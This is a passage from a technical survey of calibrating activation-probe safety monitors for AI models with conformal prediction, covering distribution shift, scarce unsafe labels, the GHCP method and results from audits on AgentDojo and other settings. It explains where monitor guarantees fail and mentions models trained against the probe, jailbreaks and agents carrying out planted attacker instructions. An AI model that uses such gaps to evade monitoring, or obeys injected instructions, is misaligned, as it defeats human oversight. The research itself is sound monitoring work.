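Each factorisation suggests a simple kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of scores P(s) changes, but P(unsafe | s), the probability that a case with score s is unsafe, stays the same. Under label shift, the share of unsafe cases changes, but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

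The missed-detection rate depends only on P(s | unsafe), so label shift leaves it unchanged, even though label shift changes the probability that a case with a given score is unsafe. In the example above, a case that scores exactly at the threshold has a 6.7% chance of being unsafe if 10% of traffic is unsafe, and a 0.65% chance if 1% is, but the monitor misses 5% of unsafe cases either way. Under covariate shift, the probability that a case is unsafe given its score stays the same, but the missed-detection rate can still change because the unsafe cases may now cluster at different scores. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a team that calibrates prediction intervals in one environment and uses them in another. The guarantee covers only the first environment, even if inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both.

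In the table above, the unsafe scores fell while the safe scores stayed the same. This is neither covariate shift nor label shift, because the probability of being unsafe at a given score and the distribution of unsafe scores have both changed.

In principle, a valid correction exists for every kind of shift. Stanton, Liu and colleagues, in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction works for any joint distribution f if it uses the right weights. Take the calibration cases and the new case as an unordered collection. The right weight for each case is the probability that it is the new one:

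pᵢ = Σ f(orderings with case i last) / Σ f(all orderings).

Exchangeability's only role in the proof is to make the weights easy to compute, by making each one equal to 1/(n + 1). Without it, the laboratory has to know enough about f to compute the weights, and f includes the distribution of the target's unsafe scores. The repairs below differ in what they assume about f.

### Density-ratio weighting

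Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, supply the weights for covariate shift. Let x be whatever the laboratory observes about a case, and let w(x) be the density of x under the target divided by its density under the reference data. Calibration case i receives the weight

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

where x is the new case, and a placeholder at minus infinity receives w(x) divided by the same sum. The laboratory then sets the threshold as in hierarchical conformal prediction. Calibration cases that are common in the target's traffic count for more and rare ones for less, so the weighted scores look like scores from the target.

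The theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution of behaviour given x is the same for the target as for the reference data.
- The reference data could have produced any x that the target can produce.
- The laboratory knows w(x), at least up to a constant factor.

A laboratory can estimate the ratio without labels by training a classifier to tell target cases from reference cases. If the classifier gives probability p that a case came from the target, the laboratory can use p/(1 − p) as the weight.

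Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 90% coverage target. They created the shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. The weighted version covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. This shows that the method works when its first condition holds, but not whether the condition holds elsewhere, because resampling cannot change the relation between x and the outcome.

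For a single new model, the choice of x determines which condition is a problem. If x includes the model's identity, the second condition fails because the reference data contain no cases from the target model. It also fails if x includes size or release date and the target is larger or newer than every reference model.

If x is the model's activations, a classifier could probably tell two models apart perfectly, which would make the weights infinite. A milder version of this happened in the aircraft-wing experiment, where one of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its output at 0.99.

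The most practical choice is to let x be the probe's score, a single number. The first condition then requires any given score, such as 2, to imply the same probability of unsafe behaviour in the target as in the reference models. Critics can fairly object that this is what is in doubt, and the bell-curve example shows how much depends on it.

Suppose first that the condition holds and that the target's unsafe scores are one standard deviation lower. For a given score to imply the same probability of being unsafe as it does for the reference models, the target's safe scores must also be one standard deviation lower, and the unsafe share of its traffic must be 0.05% instead of 1%. Density-ratio weighting then lowers the threshold by exactly one standard deviation and restores the 5% rate. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 99 weighted calibration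 cases are equivalent to about 36 unweighted ones.

Suppose instead that only the unsafe scores fall, and that 1% of traffic is still unsafe. A laboratory that knew both overall score distributions exactly would compute weights that move the threshold from 1.355 to about 1.18. The missed-detection rate would drop from 26% to about 21%, still four times the promised rate. The correction fails because 99% of the traffic is safe and its scores have not moved, so the ratio barely reflects the change.

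We can avoid the objection, at least for some labels, if x is the full text of the transcript and one fixed model reads every transcript, as in *AgentDecept*, so that the same text always gets the same score. If the label depends only on the text, such as whether it contains a false statement, the first condition holds by construction. It would not hold for a label such as "deceptive", because one model could write a falsehood by mistake and another could write the same falsehood to mislead.

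The density ratio can be computed in this case, because a language model gives a probability for every text it could write. A laboratory that has all the models can therefore work out how likely each of them was to write a given transcript. But these ratios vary enormously. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of only 0.1 per token, independently from token to token. Over 1,000 tokens its variance is 10, so n transcripts have an effective sample size of roughly n/e¹⁰, or n/22,000. For the laboratory's 2,000 transcripts, that is less than one. Making the assumption safe for text-based labels therefore makes the weights useless for long transcripts.

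### Label-shift weighting

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt the same idea to a change in how common each label is. Here w(y) is the frequency of label y in the target divided by its frequency in the reference data. When testing whether label y belongs in the prediction set, the method gives calibration case i the weight

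w(yᵢ) / [w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ) + w(y)].

The guarantee is exact if the laboratory knows the ratios. If the laboratory estimates them from labelled reference data and unlabelled target data, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and under further conditions.

A monitor that must not miss unsafe cases gains nothing from these weights. Its calibration cases are all unsafe, so they share the same w, which cancels and leaves each case with the usual weight of 1/(n + 1). Ordinary calibration on unsafe cases is therefore already valid under label shift. The weights do matter for guarantees about mixed traffic. Label frequencies also matter to whoever handles the alarms, because they affect the share of alarms that are genuine. At the threshold of 1.355, about one alarm in ten is genuine if 1% of traffic is unsafe, and about one in a hundred if 0.1% is.

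Label shift assumes that unsafe cases from the new model look like unsafe cases from the old ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas defend this assumption for diseases that cause symptoms, where an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. A new model might misbehave more or less often in the same ways as its predecessors, but it might also misbehave in new ways. If the unsafe scores have actually fallen by one standard deviation, a laboratory that assumes label shift would infer from the flagged share of 9.42% that 0.76% of traffic is unsafe, when the true figure is still 1%. It would conclude that the new model was safer than the old ones, when in fact the monitor had become worse at detecting unsafe cases.

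### The total-variation bound

The next approach doesn't try to correct the shift. It bounds the damage in terms of total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and prove that

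P(miss) ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢ · Dᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of scores and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of case i and the new case.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed, so a laboratory can apply it with the models held fixed. The laboratory draws one unsafe transcript from each of its twenty reference models and lets dᵢ be the distance between the unsafe scores of model i and those of the target. This gives a per-model guarantee, which exchangeability between models could not provide. The guarantee is useful only if the laboratory knows that the distances are small, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

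Reweighting helps when some calibration cases are similar to the new one. In a simulation with gradual drift and a 90% target, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8% of cases. Giving each case 0.99 times the weight of the one after it raised coverage to 88.8%. On Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, the same weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. When they shuffled the electricity data to make them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the lower coverage in the original data came from their order.

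These experiments had hundreds or thousands of past cases, but a laboratory with twenty reference models can discard at most one. This is because the minimum of 19 reference models for a 5% target now applies to the sum of the weights, and no weight can exceed 1. With 100 reference models, the laboratory could discard 81 and use the 19 nearest to the new model.

If every reference model is far from the target, neither adding more such models nor reweighting them with fixed weights can remove the gap. A usable threshold requires the reference cases to hold at least 95% of the total weight, so if each Dᵢ is at least D, the second term of the bound is at least 0.95D whatever the weights. Shrinking it further would require shifting more weight onto the placeholder, and the monitor would then flag everything.

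However, this argument concerns the bound, and the actual loss may be smaller or even zero. For example, a target whose unsafe scores are higher than the references' is far from them in total variation but easier to monitor. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will cause too many errors or too few. The argument also does not apply to density-ratio weights, which depend on the data and can correct a large shift if the ratio is known and the distributions overlap.

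The main obstacle is finding the distances for a single new model, because they depend on the target's unsafe scores, which the laboratory does not have. A laboratory might instead assume that the total variation distance between successive releases is at most ε. With twenty equally weighted releases, the bound on the extra missed detections is then 20ε. To keep this within five percentage points, ε must be at most 0.25%, which for bell curves means a shift of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per release.

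### Worst-case guarantees within a divergence ball

A laboratory could also choose its threshold so that the guarantee holds under every shift up to a stated size. Barber and colleagues attribute this approach to Cauchois and colleagues, whose method assumes that the new distribution lies within a fixed f-divergence of the old one. The f-divergences, which include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measure how much two distributions differ. The set of all distributions within the limit is called a ball.

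For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case takes one line to work out. If the divergence of the target's unsafe scores from the reference scores is at most ρ, and the missed-detection rate is m on the reference models and m′ on the target, then

m′ · ln(m′/m) + (1 − m′) · ln((1 − m′)/(1 − m)) ≤ ρ.

The largest m′ that satisfies this inequality is the worst case. To promise 5% on the target, the laboratory sets m′ to 5% and solves for the smaller rate m it must achieve on the reference models. Shifting a bell curve by d standard deviations gives ρ = d²/2, so the earlier example can be compared with both kinds of bound. The figures below assume many calibration cases from a single reference distribution.

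| Fall in unsafe scores | Actual missed-detection rate | Limit from the total-variation bound | Worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 41% | 19% |
| One standard deviation | 26.0% | 67% | 38% |

The total-variation limit is loose partly because the theorem covers any kind of sequence. If the calibration cases all have the same distribution and the new case is independent of them, the extra missed detections are at most the total variation d itself, which gives limits of 25% and 43%.

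The Kullback–Leibler limits are tighter, but guaranteeing 5% throughout the ball still causes many false alarms. For the smaller ball, the laboratory must cut the reference rate to 0.16%, and the monitor would flag 48% of safe cases. For the larger ball, the rate must be less than one in a million, which would take over a million calibration cases, and the monitor would flag 96% of safe cases. If the laboratory knew that the scores had moved down by exactly one standard deviation, it could restore the 5% rate while flagging only 36% of safe cases. The additional false alarms come from guarding against more damaging shifts of the same size.

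The theorem also gives no method for choosing ρ. An unlabelled sample from the target is not enough to determine it, for the same reason that the flagged share barely changed in the earlier example.

### Guarantees across several environments

Other work treats each source of data as an environment and asks for a guarantee in a new one. Mallick and colleagues say that Duchi and colleagues (2025) mainly study "batch coverage", which concerns a whole batch of cases from an environment instead of a single case. For a monitor, a guarantee of this kind would be

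P(the monitor misses more than a share α of the target's batch) ≤ δ.

If the models are exchangeable and their batches are the same size, the laboratory can get such a guarantee with δ = 1/(K + 1) by using the lowest threshold that any reference model needs. For a larger δ, it can use the k-th lowest threshold instead, where k is δ(K + 1) rounded down. With twenty models and δ = 10%, this is the second-lowest. The rule uses only the observed batches, so the laboratory doesn't need to know each model's true missed-detection rate.

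Having many environments shows how much models differ from one another, and the rule allows for differences of that size. But it does not correct for shift, because it still assumes that the target model is drawn from the same population as the others. Drift from release to release violates that assumption.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Unlabelled transcripts from the target are easy to collect, but Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no method can do without target labels if the shift is unrestricted. This holds even when the laboratory knows the reference distribution completely, labels included, and has unlimited unlabelled data from the target.

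The proof compares two possible targets whose unlabelled data are identical. Let A be a group of low-scoring transcripts that makes up 2% of the target's traffic. In the first case, unsafe transcripts occur only among the high scorers and make up 1% of traffic. In the second, every transcript in A is unsafe as well, so A contains two-thirds of all unsafe transcripts. To miss at most 5% of unsafe transcripts in the second case, a monitor has to flag at least 92.5% of A. The monitor has the same data in both cases, so it must flag just as much of A in the first, where all of these alarms are false and amount to at least 1.85% of traffic.

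Han and colleagues prove that any method that achieves a per-class guarantee without labels from the target must raise unnecessary alarms on at least some targets. Such guarantees are still possible, since flagging everything always satisfies them. The paper also says explicitly that the result does not rule out useful guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a bounded density ratio, because each of these assumptions excludes some of the possible targets.

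Han and colleagues observed this failure in experiments, although they used images and recordings of human movement rather than language models. They calibrated a separate threshold for each class on the original data, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured coverage after a shift.

| Shift | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Same movements, new camera angle | 92.8% | 87.5% |
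| Same movements, new people | 88.1% | 77.2% |
| Photographs with added corruption | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Movements from a different dataset and sensor | 49.4% | 0.1% |

No one could have predicted from the original thresholds which of these would happen. A laboratory with twenty reference models has the same problem, because its calibration is the same whether the target model's difference from them is like a new camera angle or like a new sensor.

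### The case for stating the assumption anyway

Defenders of these methods can reply that all evidence about a new model depends on assumptions, and that an explicit assumption is better than an unstated belief that the old threshold will still work. Han and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a system first state how the new data relate to the old. Once a laboratory writes "the target's unsafe scores are at most half a standard deviation lower", others can dispute the number and work out what follows if it is wrong.

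Barber and colleagues add that choosing weights requires only a rough idea of which cases are most similar to the new one. Their method with fixed weights also remains fully valid if the data turn out to be exchangeable, whereas density-ratio weighting with wrong weights has no guarantee even when there was no shift to correct.

Unlabelled data from the target can test parts of the assumption. Under label shift, the target's overall score distribution must be a mixture of the reference models' safe and unsafe distributions, so any other distribution rules out label shift. The data can also reveal target scores outside the range of the reference data, where density-ratio weighting cannot work. Passing these tests doesn't confirm the assumption. In the bell-curve example, the flagged share was compatible with label shift, but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong.

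A laboratory can test this more directly on the reference models by treating each past release in turn as the target, calibrating on its predecessors and measuring how far its unsafe scores moved. This requires the changes between successive models to be exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than that the models themselves are exchangeable. Twenty releases give 19 changes, and if the next change is exchangeable with them, it exceeds the largest of them with probability at most 1/20. This bound can hold even under steady drift, because a constant change from one release to the next is compatible with exchangeable changes.

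This seems to be the most defensible guarantee that reference models can support after a shift, but it covers only the kinds of change that have happened before. A target model produced by a new training method, or one trained against the probe, may have changed in a way unlike any of the 19 earlier changes.

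## Theorems: what labelled cases from the target model add

A laboratory that has labelled cases from the target model no longer has to assume that the model resembles its predecessors. Because the model stays fixed, split conformal prediction limits the missed-detection rate of this particular model, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. A threshold calibrated on customer-service requests, for example, has no guarantee for coding tasks.

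The laboratory can still train the probe on the reference models and keep all its labelled cases from the target model for calibration, because a probe that transfers badly only adds false alarms.

As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the conformal guarantee controls only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets. With 99 unsafe calibration cases and a 5% target, there is a 44% chance that the laboratory's own threshold misses more than 5% of the model's unsafe cases. A laboratory may prefer a threshold that meets the target with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

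### A threshold with stated confidence

Take n independent unsafe cases from the target model and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. Let r be the model's missed-detection rate at this threshold, and let q be the score below which exactly a share α of its unsafe cases fall.

1. The rate r exceeds α only if the threshold lies above q.
2. The threshold lies above q only if fewer than k of the n calibration scores fall below q.
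3. Each calibration score falls below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution.

Therefore

P(r > α) = Σⱼ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

Equivalently, r follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The laboratory chooses the largest k for which the sum is at most δ, the risk of failure it accepts. Ties only make the rule more conservative, because the monitor flags scores equal to the threshold.

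The smallest usable sample has k = 1, with the threshold at the lowest score. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, and requiring it to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Bounding the missed-detection rate at 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 unsafe cases, and bounding it at 1% requires 299. Bounding the average rate at 5% or 1% requires only 19 or 99 cases. With 19 cases and the threshold at the lowest score, the missed-detection rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The bounds that hold for most models use the same formula as the 95% confidence bounds here, but they require 59 or 299 models. Cases from one model are usually easier to collect.

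The formula is older than its use on language models. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the same minimum for classifiers that must keep one kind of error below a limit while minimizing the other.

The table compares the two rules for a 5% target. The last column uses the idealised probe with an AUROC of 0.98, which flags 9% of safe cases when it misses exactly 5% of unsafe ones.

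| Unsafe cases from the target | Threshold for the average guarantee | Threshold for 95% confidence | Safe cases typically flagged at the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | None | 100% |
| 59 | 3rd-lowest | Lowest | 19% |
| 99 | 5th-lowest | 2nd-lowest | 17% |
| 299 | 15th-lowest | 9th-lowest | 13% |
| 999 | 50th-lowest | 39th-lowest | 11% |

The margin needed for a given level of confidence shrinks as cases accumulate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, but measuring an error rate precisely takes more. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023), a laboratory needs 1,806 cases to be 95% sure that the true rate is within one percentage point of a 5% target, and 7,278 to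 be sure it is within half a point.

### Why the cases must be independent

Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee but not for the confidence bound. In the earlier example of 100 shuffled transcripts, the 99 calibration transcripts determine which one is last, so the monitor's miss rate given those 99 is always 0% or 100%. That rate averages 5% over all shuffles, as the average guarantee allows, but it doesn't follow the Beta distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws when they prove the confidence bound.

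Dependence causes more trouble in practice when many transcripts share a prompt. Suppose a laboratory finds one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) and collects 59 unsafe transcripts with it. In the extreme case, the probe gives every transcript from the same jailbreak the same score, so the 59 transcripts amount to one independent case and their shared score becomes the threshold. The monitor then flags every further transcript from this jailbreak. But if the jailbreak was drawn at random from a large population, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of jailbreaks, so there is a 95% chance that the monitor misses more than 5% of unsafe transcripts across the population.

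Marques F. proves that in an unlimited exchangeable sequence without ties, the long-run error rate follows the Beta distribution even if the cases are not independent. This does not contradict the point above, because that rate is for the continuation of the same sequence, which in this example means more transcripts from the same jailbreak. Exchangeability does not constrain the rate across jailbreaks. The laboratory can bound that rate by drawing a new prompt independently for each calibration case.

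The bound also requires a frozen probe. "Full" conformal prediction, the original version of the method, refits its scoring function with each new case included. This preserves the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a badly chosen scoring function, roughly a fraction α of calibration sets produce prediction sets that are wrong for practically every new case. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) notes that the confidence guarantee returns if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes in its data barely change its output.

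### Safe cases are plentiful

To limit false alarms, the laboratory applies the same bound to safe cases and counts down from the highest score. At 95% confidence, it needs 59 safe cases for a 5% false-alarm rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A new model can answer thousands of ordinary prompts before release, and most of its answers will be safe.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds if a laboratory treats all of its traffic as safe instead of labelling it, because the unsafe cases hidden in it will mostly have high scores and push the threshold up. The higher threshold also makes the monitor miss more unsafe cases. With the idealised probe, a threshold set on clean data to give 1% false alarms misses 25% of unsafe cases. If 1% of the calibration traffic is unsafe, the threshold rises until the monitor flags only about 0.4% of safe cases and misses 37% of unsafe ones.

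A monitor with one threshold may have to meet both limits. The safe cases set the minimum threshold and the unsafe cases set the maximum, but the minimum may exceed the maximum, in which case no threshold meets both limits. If the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow bell curves of equal width, no threshold can keep both error rates at or below 5% unless the AUROC is at least 0.99, however much calibration data the laboratory has.

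### Unsafe cases are scarce

Guaranteeing a limit on missed detections requires unsafe cases from the target model, which a well-behaved model rarely produces. A laboratory must label about 5,900 answers to find 59 unsafe ones if one answer in 100 is unsafe, and about 590,000 if one in 10,000 is. At that lower rate, a 1% limit on missed detections would require about three million labelled answers.

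The laboratory has to search for unsafe cases independently of the probe's score. If it labels only the answers that the probe flags, the unsafe cases it finds will be the high-scoring ones. The threshold will then be too high, and the monitor will seem to miss almost nothing.

Attacking the model produces more cases, but not always enough. In the AgentDojo test, one part of a four-setting audit, Gao planned 1,190 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They yielded only the 38 unsafe cases mentioned earlier. Even if all 38 had been available for calibration, they would not have supported a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

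A threshold calibrated on successful attacks guarantees a limit on missed detections for attacks of the same kind, not for misbehaviour the model produces unprompted. If the laboratory instead fine-tunes the model until it misbehaves, the labelled cases come from a different model, and the guarantee again depends on assumptions about shift.

If a laboratory labels 10,000 independent answers and finds none unsafe, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the model's answers to such prompts are unsafe. The share that are both unsafe and unflagged is then also below 0.03%, whatever the monitor does. For many purposes, this may be more useful than a guarantee about the fraction of unsafe answers the monitor catches. But 0.03% of a million answers is 300, and the laboratory cannot tell from this result how many of those the monitor would catch.

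### Combining a few target cases with the reference models

A laboratory may have many unsafe cases from its reference models but only ten from the target, too few for a limit on their own. Hierarchical conformal prediction cannot use those ten. Mallick and colleagues designed Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction (GHCP) for this situation. For a monitor with o labelled unsafe cases from the target, GHCP works as follows.

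1. **Selection.** Keep the reference models that have more than o unsafe cases. The others can help to train the scoring function.
2. **Donated group size.** Choose one of the selected models at random, pretend that the target has the same number of cases, N, and remove the chosen model from calibration. This makes the target's group size comparable with the others, although only o of its N cases have scores.
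3. **Local training.** Use the first half of the target's o cases to adapt the scoring function to the target, and do the same in every calibration model with the same number of cases.
4. **Threshold.** Give the target and each remaining calibration model equal weight, and divide each model's weight equally among its cases not used in local training. The target's unseen cases go to a placeholder at minus infinity. The threshold is the highest score with no more than a share α of the total weight below it.

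If M models pass the selection and h is half of o, rounded down, the placeholder has weight (N − o)/(M(N − h)), which shrinks as the laboratory labels more target cases. In one simulation, Mallick and colleagues used twenty reference groups of 21 cases each and a 5% error target. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction and GHCP both needed half of the groups for training. The remaining ten were too few for the ordinary method at that target, so its prediction intervals were infinite. GHCP gives finite intervals here once it has 14 cases from the new group.

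With a 10% error target, both methods gave finite intervals. The widths below come from 1,000 repetitions, and coverage stayed between 89% and 93%.

| Cases from the new group | Interval width with local training | Interval width without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 26.7 |

Most of the improvement came from local training. Each simulated group had its own offset, which data from other groups couldn't reveal. For a probe, the equivalent would be a model whose unsafe scores are all somewhat lower than usual. The laboratory could subtract the average of that model's first few unsafe scores from each of its scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within a model and the models' averages have a standard deviation of τ, raw scores from a random model have variance 1 + τ². Subtracting the average of m cases changes this to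 1 + 1/m, so with five cases the adjustment helps only if τ is greater than about 0.45. Mallick and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation without group offsets and with the best possible global predictor, where relying heavily on local data widened the intervals.

They also tried GHCP on American census data. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 Californian areas as references and one as the new area, and predicted the incomes of recent immigrants with a 90% coverage target. Hierarchical conformal prediction gave intervals with an average width of $531,277. With 20 cases from the new area, GHCP reduced this to $174,906 and still covered 93.8% of incomes. Split conformal prediction on those 20 cases alone gave an average width of $211,223, and with fewer cases the average width was infinite.

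The guarantee rests on three assumptions, here stated for models:

- **A1:** The target and the reference models are exchangeable in their recorded characteristics and in how their cases are distributed.
- **A2:** The numbers of cases from the reference models are exchangeable, and they are unrelated to the models' characteristics and to how their cases are distributed.
- **A3:** The cases from each model are independent draws from that model's own distribution.

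A1 fails if the target is the newest in a drifting series, just as it does for the basic hierarchical method. A2 is doubtful for unsafe cases, because a model that misbehaves often may also misbehave more blatantly and so have higher scores. A laboratory could collect the same number of unsafe cases from every model, but this would exclude models that rarely misbehave. Mallick and colleagues tested violations of A2 by making group size correlate with the group's offset. Even at a correlation of 0.75, coverage never fell below 89.1%, which is within sampling error of the intended 90%. This is reassuring about moderate violations, but the theorem does not cover them.

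Even when all three assumptions hold, GHCP guarantees only an average over models, because its probability includes the draw of the target model. For example, a laboratory has 100 unsafe cases from each of twenty reference models and ten from the target model. It uses a frozen probe without local training, so all twenty reference models pass the selection, and GHCP uses the size of one of them. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, the placeholder takes 4.5% of the weight and each case takes 0.05%. If eight of the ten target cases score below every reference case, they add only 0.4%, which brings the total to 4.9%. The threshold therefore stays among the reference scores, and the monitor misses eight cases that the laboratory has already labelled as unsafe. Local training would move the threshold in the right direction, but the 5% would still be an average over models.

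The laboratory can use the ten cases to test the monitor on the target itself. It sets the threshold from the reference models alone and checks how many of the target's unsafe cases the monitor catches. If the cases are independent and the monitor catches all ten, the target's missed-detection rate is below 26% at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% with 20 cases and 5% with 59, if the monitor again catches them all. These limits are weak for small samples, but they apply to the model the laboratory is about to release, whether or not it resembles any other.

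### What ends the guarantee

A guarantee based on the target model's own cases holds only while the model and its source of prompts stay the same. When the developer releases a further-trained version of the model, the old cases come from a different model. The laboratory then needs either 59 new unsafe cases or a reason to believe the scores have barely changed. Changing the system prompt or an agent's tools can have the same effect, because it changes the text from which the model computes its activations.

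Using one calibration set repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. The laboratory can apply a single threshold to millions of new cases, because the 95% confidence is about that threshold's error rate. But if it tries ten probes on the same calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, it has ten chances of being misled. It can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence for each probe, which raises the minimum from 59 unsafe cases to 104. This correction doesn't work if the laboratory keeps redesigning the probe in response to errors on the calibration set, because the candidates then depend on the data. Gao adds that the bound does not cover a series of redeployments in which each depends on the results of the last. Even with fresh, independent calibration data for each release, the probability that at least one of twenty thresholds fails could be as high as 64% if each has 95% confidence.

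A guarantee for single steps does not apply to whole tasks. If an agent's task has n safe steps and each independently triggers a false alarm with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Steps in a task | False alarms per task at 5% per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Steps in one task are rarely independent. Gao points out that without independence, an alarm rate of p per step over n steps can give a rate per task anywhere from p to np (capped at 100%). At 5% per step and ten steps, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, and 50% if no task sets it off more than once.

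A laboratory that wants at most 5% false alarms per ten-step task could therefore aim for 0.5% per step. This keeps the task within the 5% limit however its steps depend on one another, but calibration takes at least 598 independent steps. Calibrating on whole tasks, as the robotics researchers did, is simpler. It takes 59 independent safe tasks, or 590 steps, and the steps within a task can depend on one another in any way.

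## Experiments: thresholds calibrated and tested on the same model

When the model stays the same, a calibrated threshold relies mainly on the assumption that new prompts and tasks come from the same source as the calibration cases. Five studies, not all of which use internal signals, give evidence on how well this assumption holds and how much the resulting monitors catch. Gao audited probes in four settings, and Ashok and May predicted several kinds of behaviour from activations. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built conformal probes for true and false statements on 16 models, one model at a time. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set limits on both false alarms and missed detections. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) changed the subject of the questions between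 calibration and test.

| Study | Signal | Error that the calibration targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Activations, alone or combined with the visible text | False alarms |
| Ashok and May | Activations at the end of the prompt | Wrong predictions among the confident ones |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Activations at every token of a statement | Prediction sets that omit the right label |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Scores from separate models, or the model's own token probabilities, but no activations | False alarms or missed detections |
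| Wang and colleagues | Half from internal layers, half from how often the model gives an answer | Prediction sets that omit every correct answer |

If researchers shuffle the cases before splitting them into calibration and test sets, the error rate should meet its target, so the test mainly measures how useful the monitor is. To test whether exchangeability holds, they need to calibrate on one set of tasks and test on another.

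### Four settings under one protocol

Gao examined four monitors:

- On Models Under Pressure, a collection of user requests, the monitor looks for requests where the stakes are high.
- On LASR, a refusal benchmark, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- On AgentDojo, it predicts whether Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an attacker's planted instruction. It reads the activations at the model's first step after seeing the planted text.
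- On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web agent will fail its task in SuiteCRM, a customer-management application. It reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations before each browser action.

A refusal is not unsafe in the ordinary sense, but "unsafe" here means whatever the monitor is looking for.

In each setting, Gao trained the probe, froze it and set thresholds on separate safe cases. The thresholds had to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 5% or 10%. Gao then ran the test once, without replacing failed runs or changing any layer, model or threshold afterwards. Each monitor had to detect at least 80% of unsafe cases at both false-alarm limits. Gao set this minimum before analysing the thresholds. The two agent tests followed this protocol from the start. The other two tests are weaker evidence because they reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had inspected.

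In AgentDojo, false alarms and detections are counted per set of ten attempts at the same task under the same attack. A false alarm occurs if any safe attempt in the set exceeds the threshold, and a detection occurs if any unsafe attempt does. A set with both kinds of attempt counts towards both rates. Counting by set suits a system that may retry a task, but it doesn't estimate the error rate of a single run.

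The table shows the results for the main probe in each setting, without help from the visible text.

| Setting | Safe cases for calibration | AUROC | False alarms and detections, 5% budget | False alarms and detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% and 50.0% | 2.0% and 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% and 71.9% | 8.7% and 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
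| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor reached 80% detection at either budget, but activations improved detection on some tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them to a monitor that read only the visible text raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. In AgentDojo, adding them did not help. At the 10% budget, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same 22 of 38 unsafe cases.

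Gao attributes the failures to too few calibration cases, poor separation between safe and unsafe scores, and a mismatch between calibration and test data, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Too few independent cases

For ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had 23 independent safe cases for calibration. At 95% confidence, the 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 and the 5% budget requires 59. The protocol therefore allowed no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao records this as an abstention because it would otherwise look like a perfect false-alarm rate.

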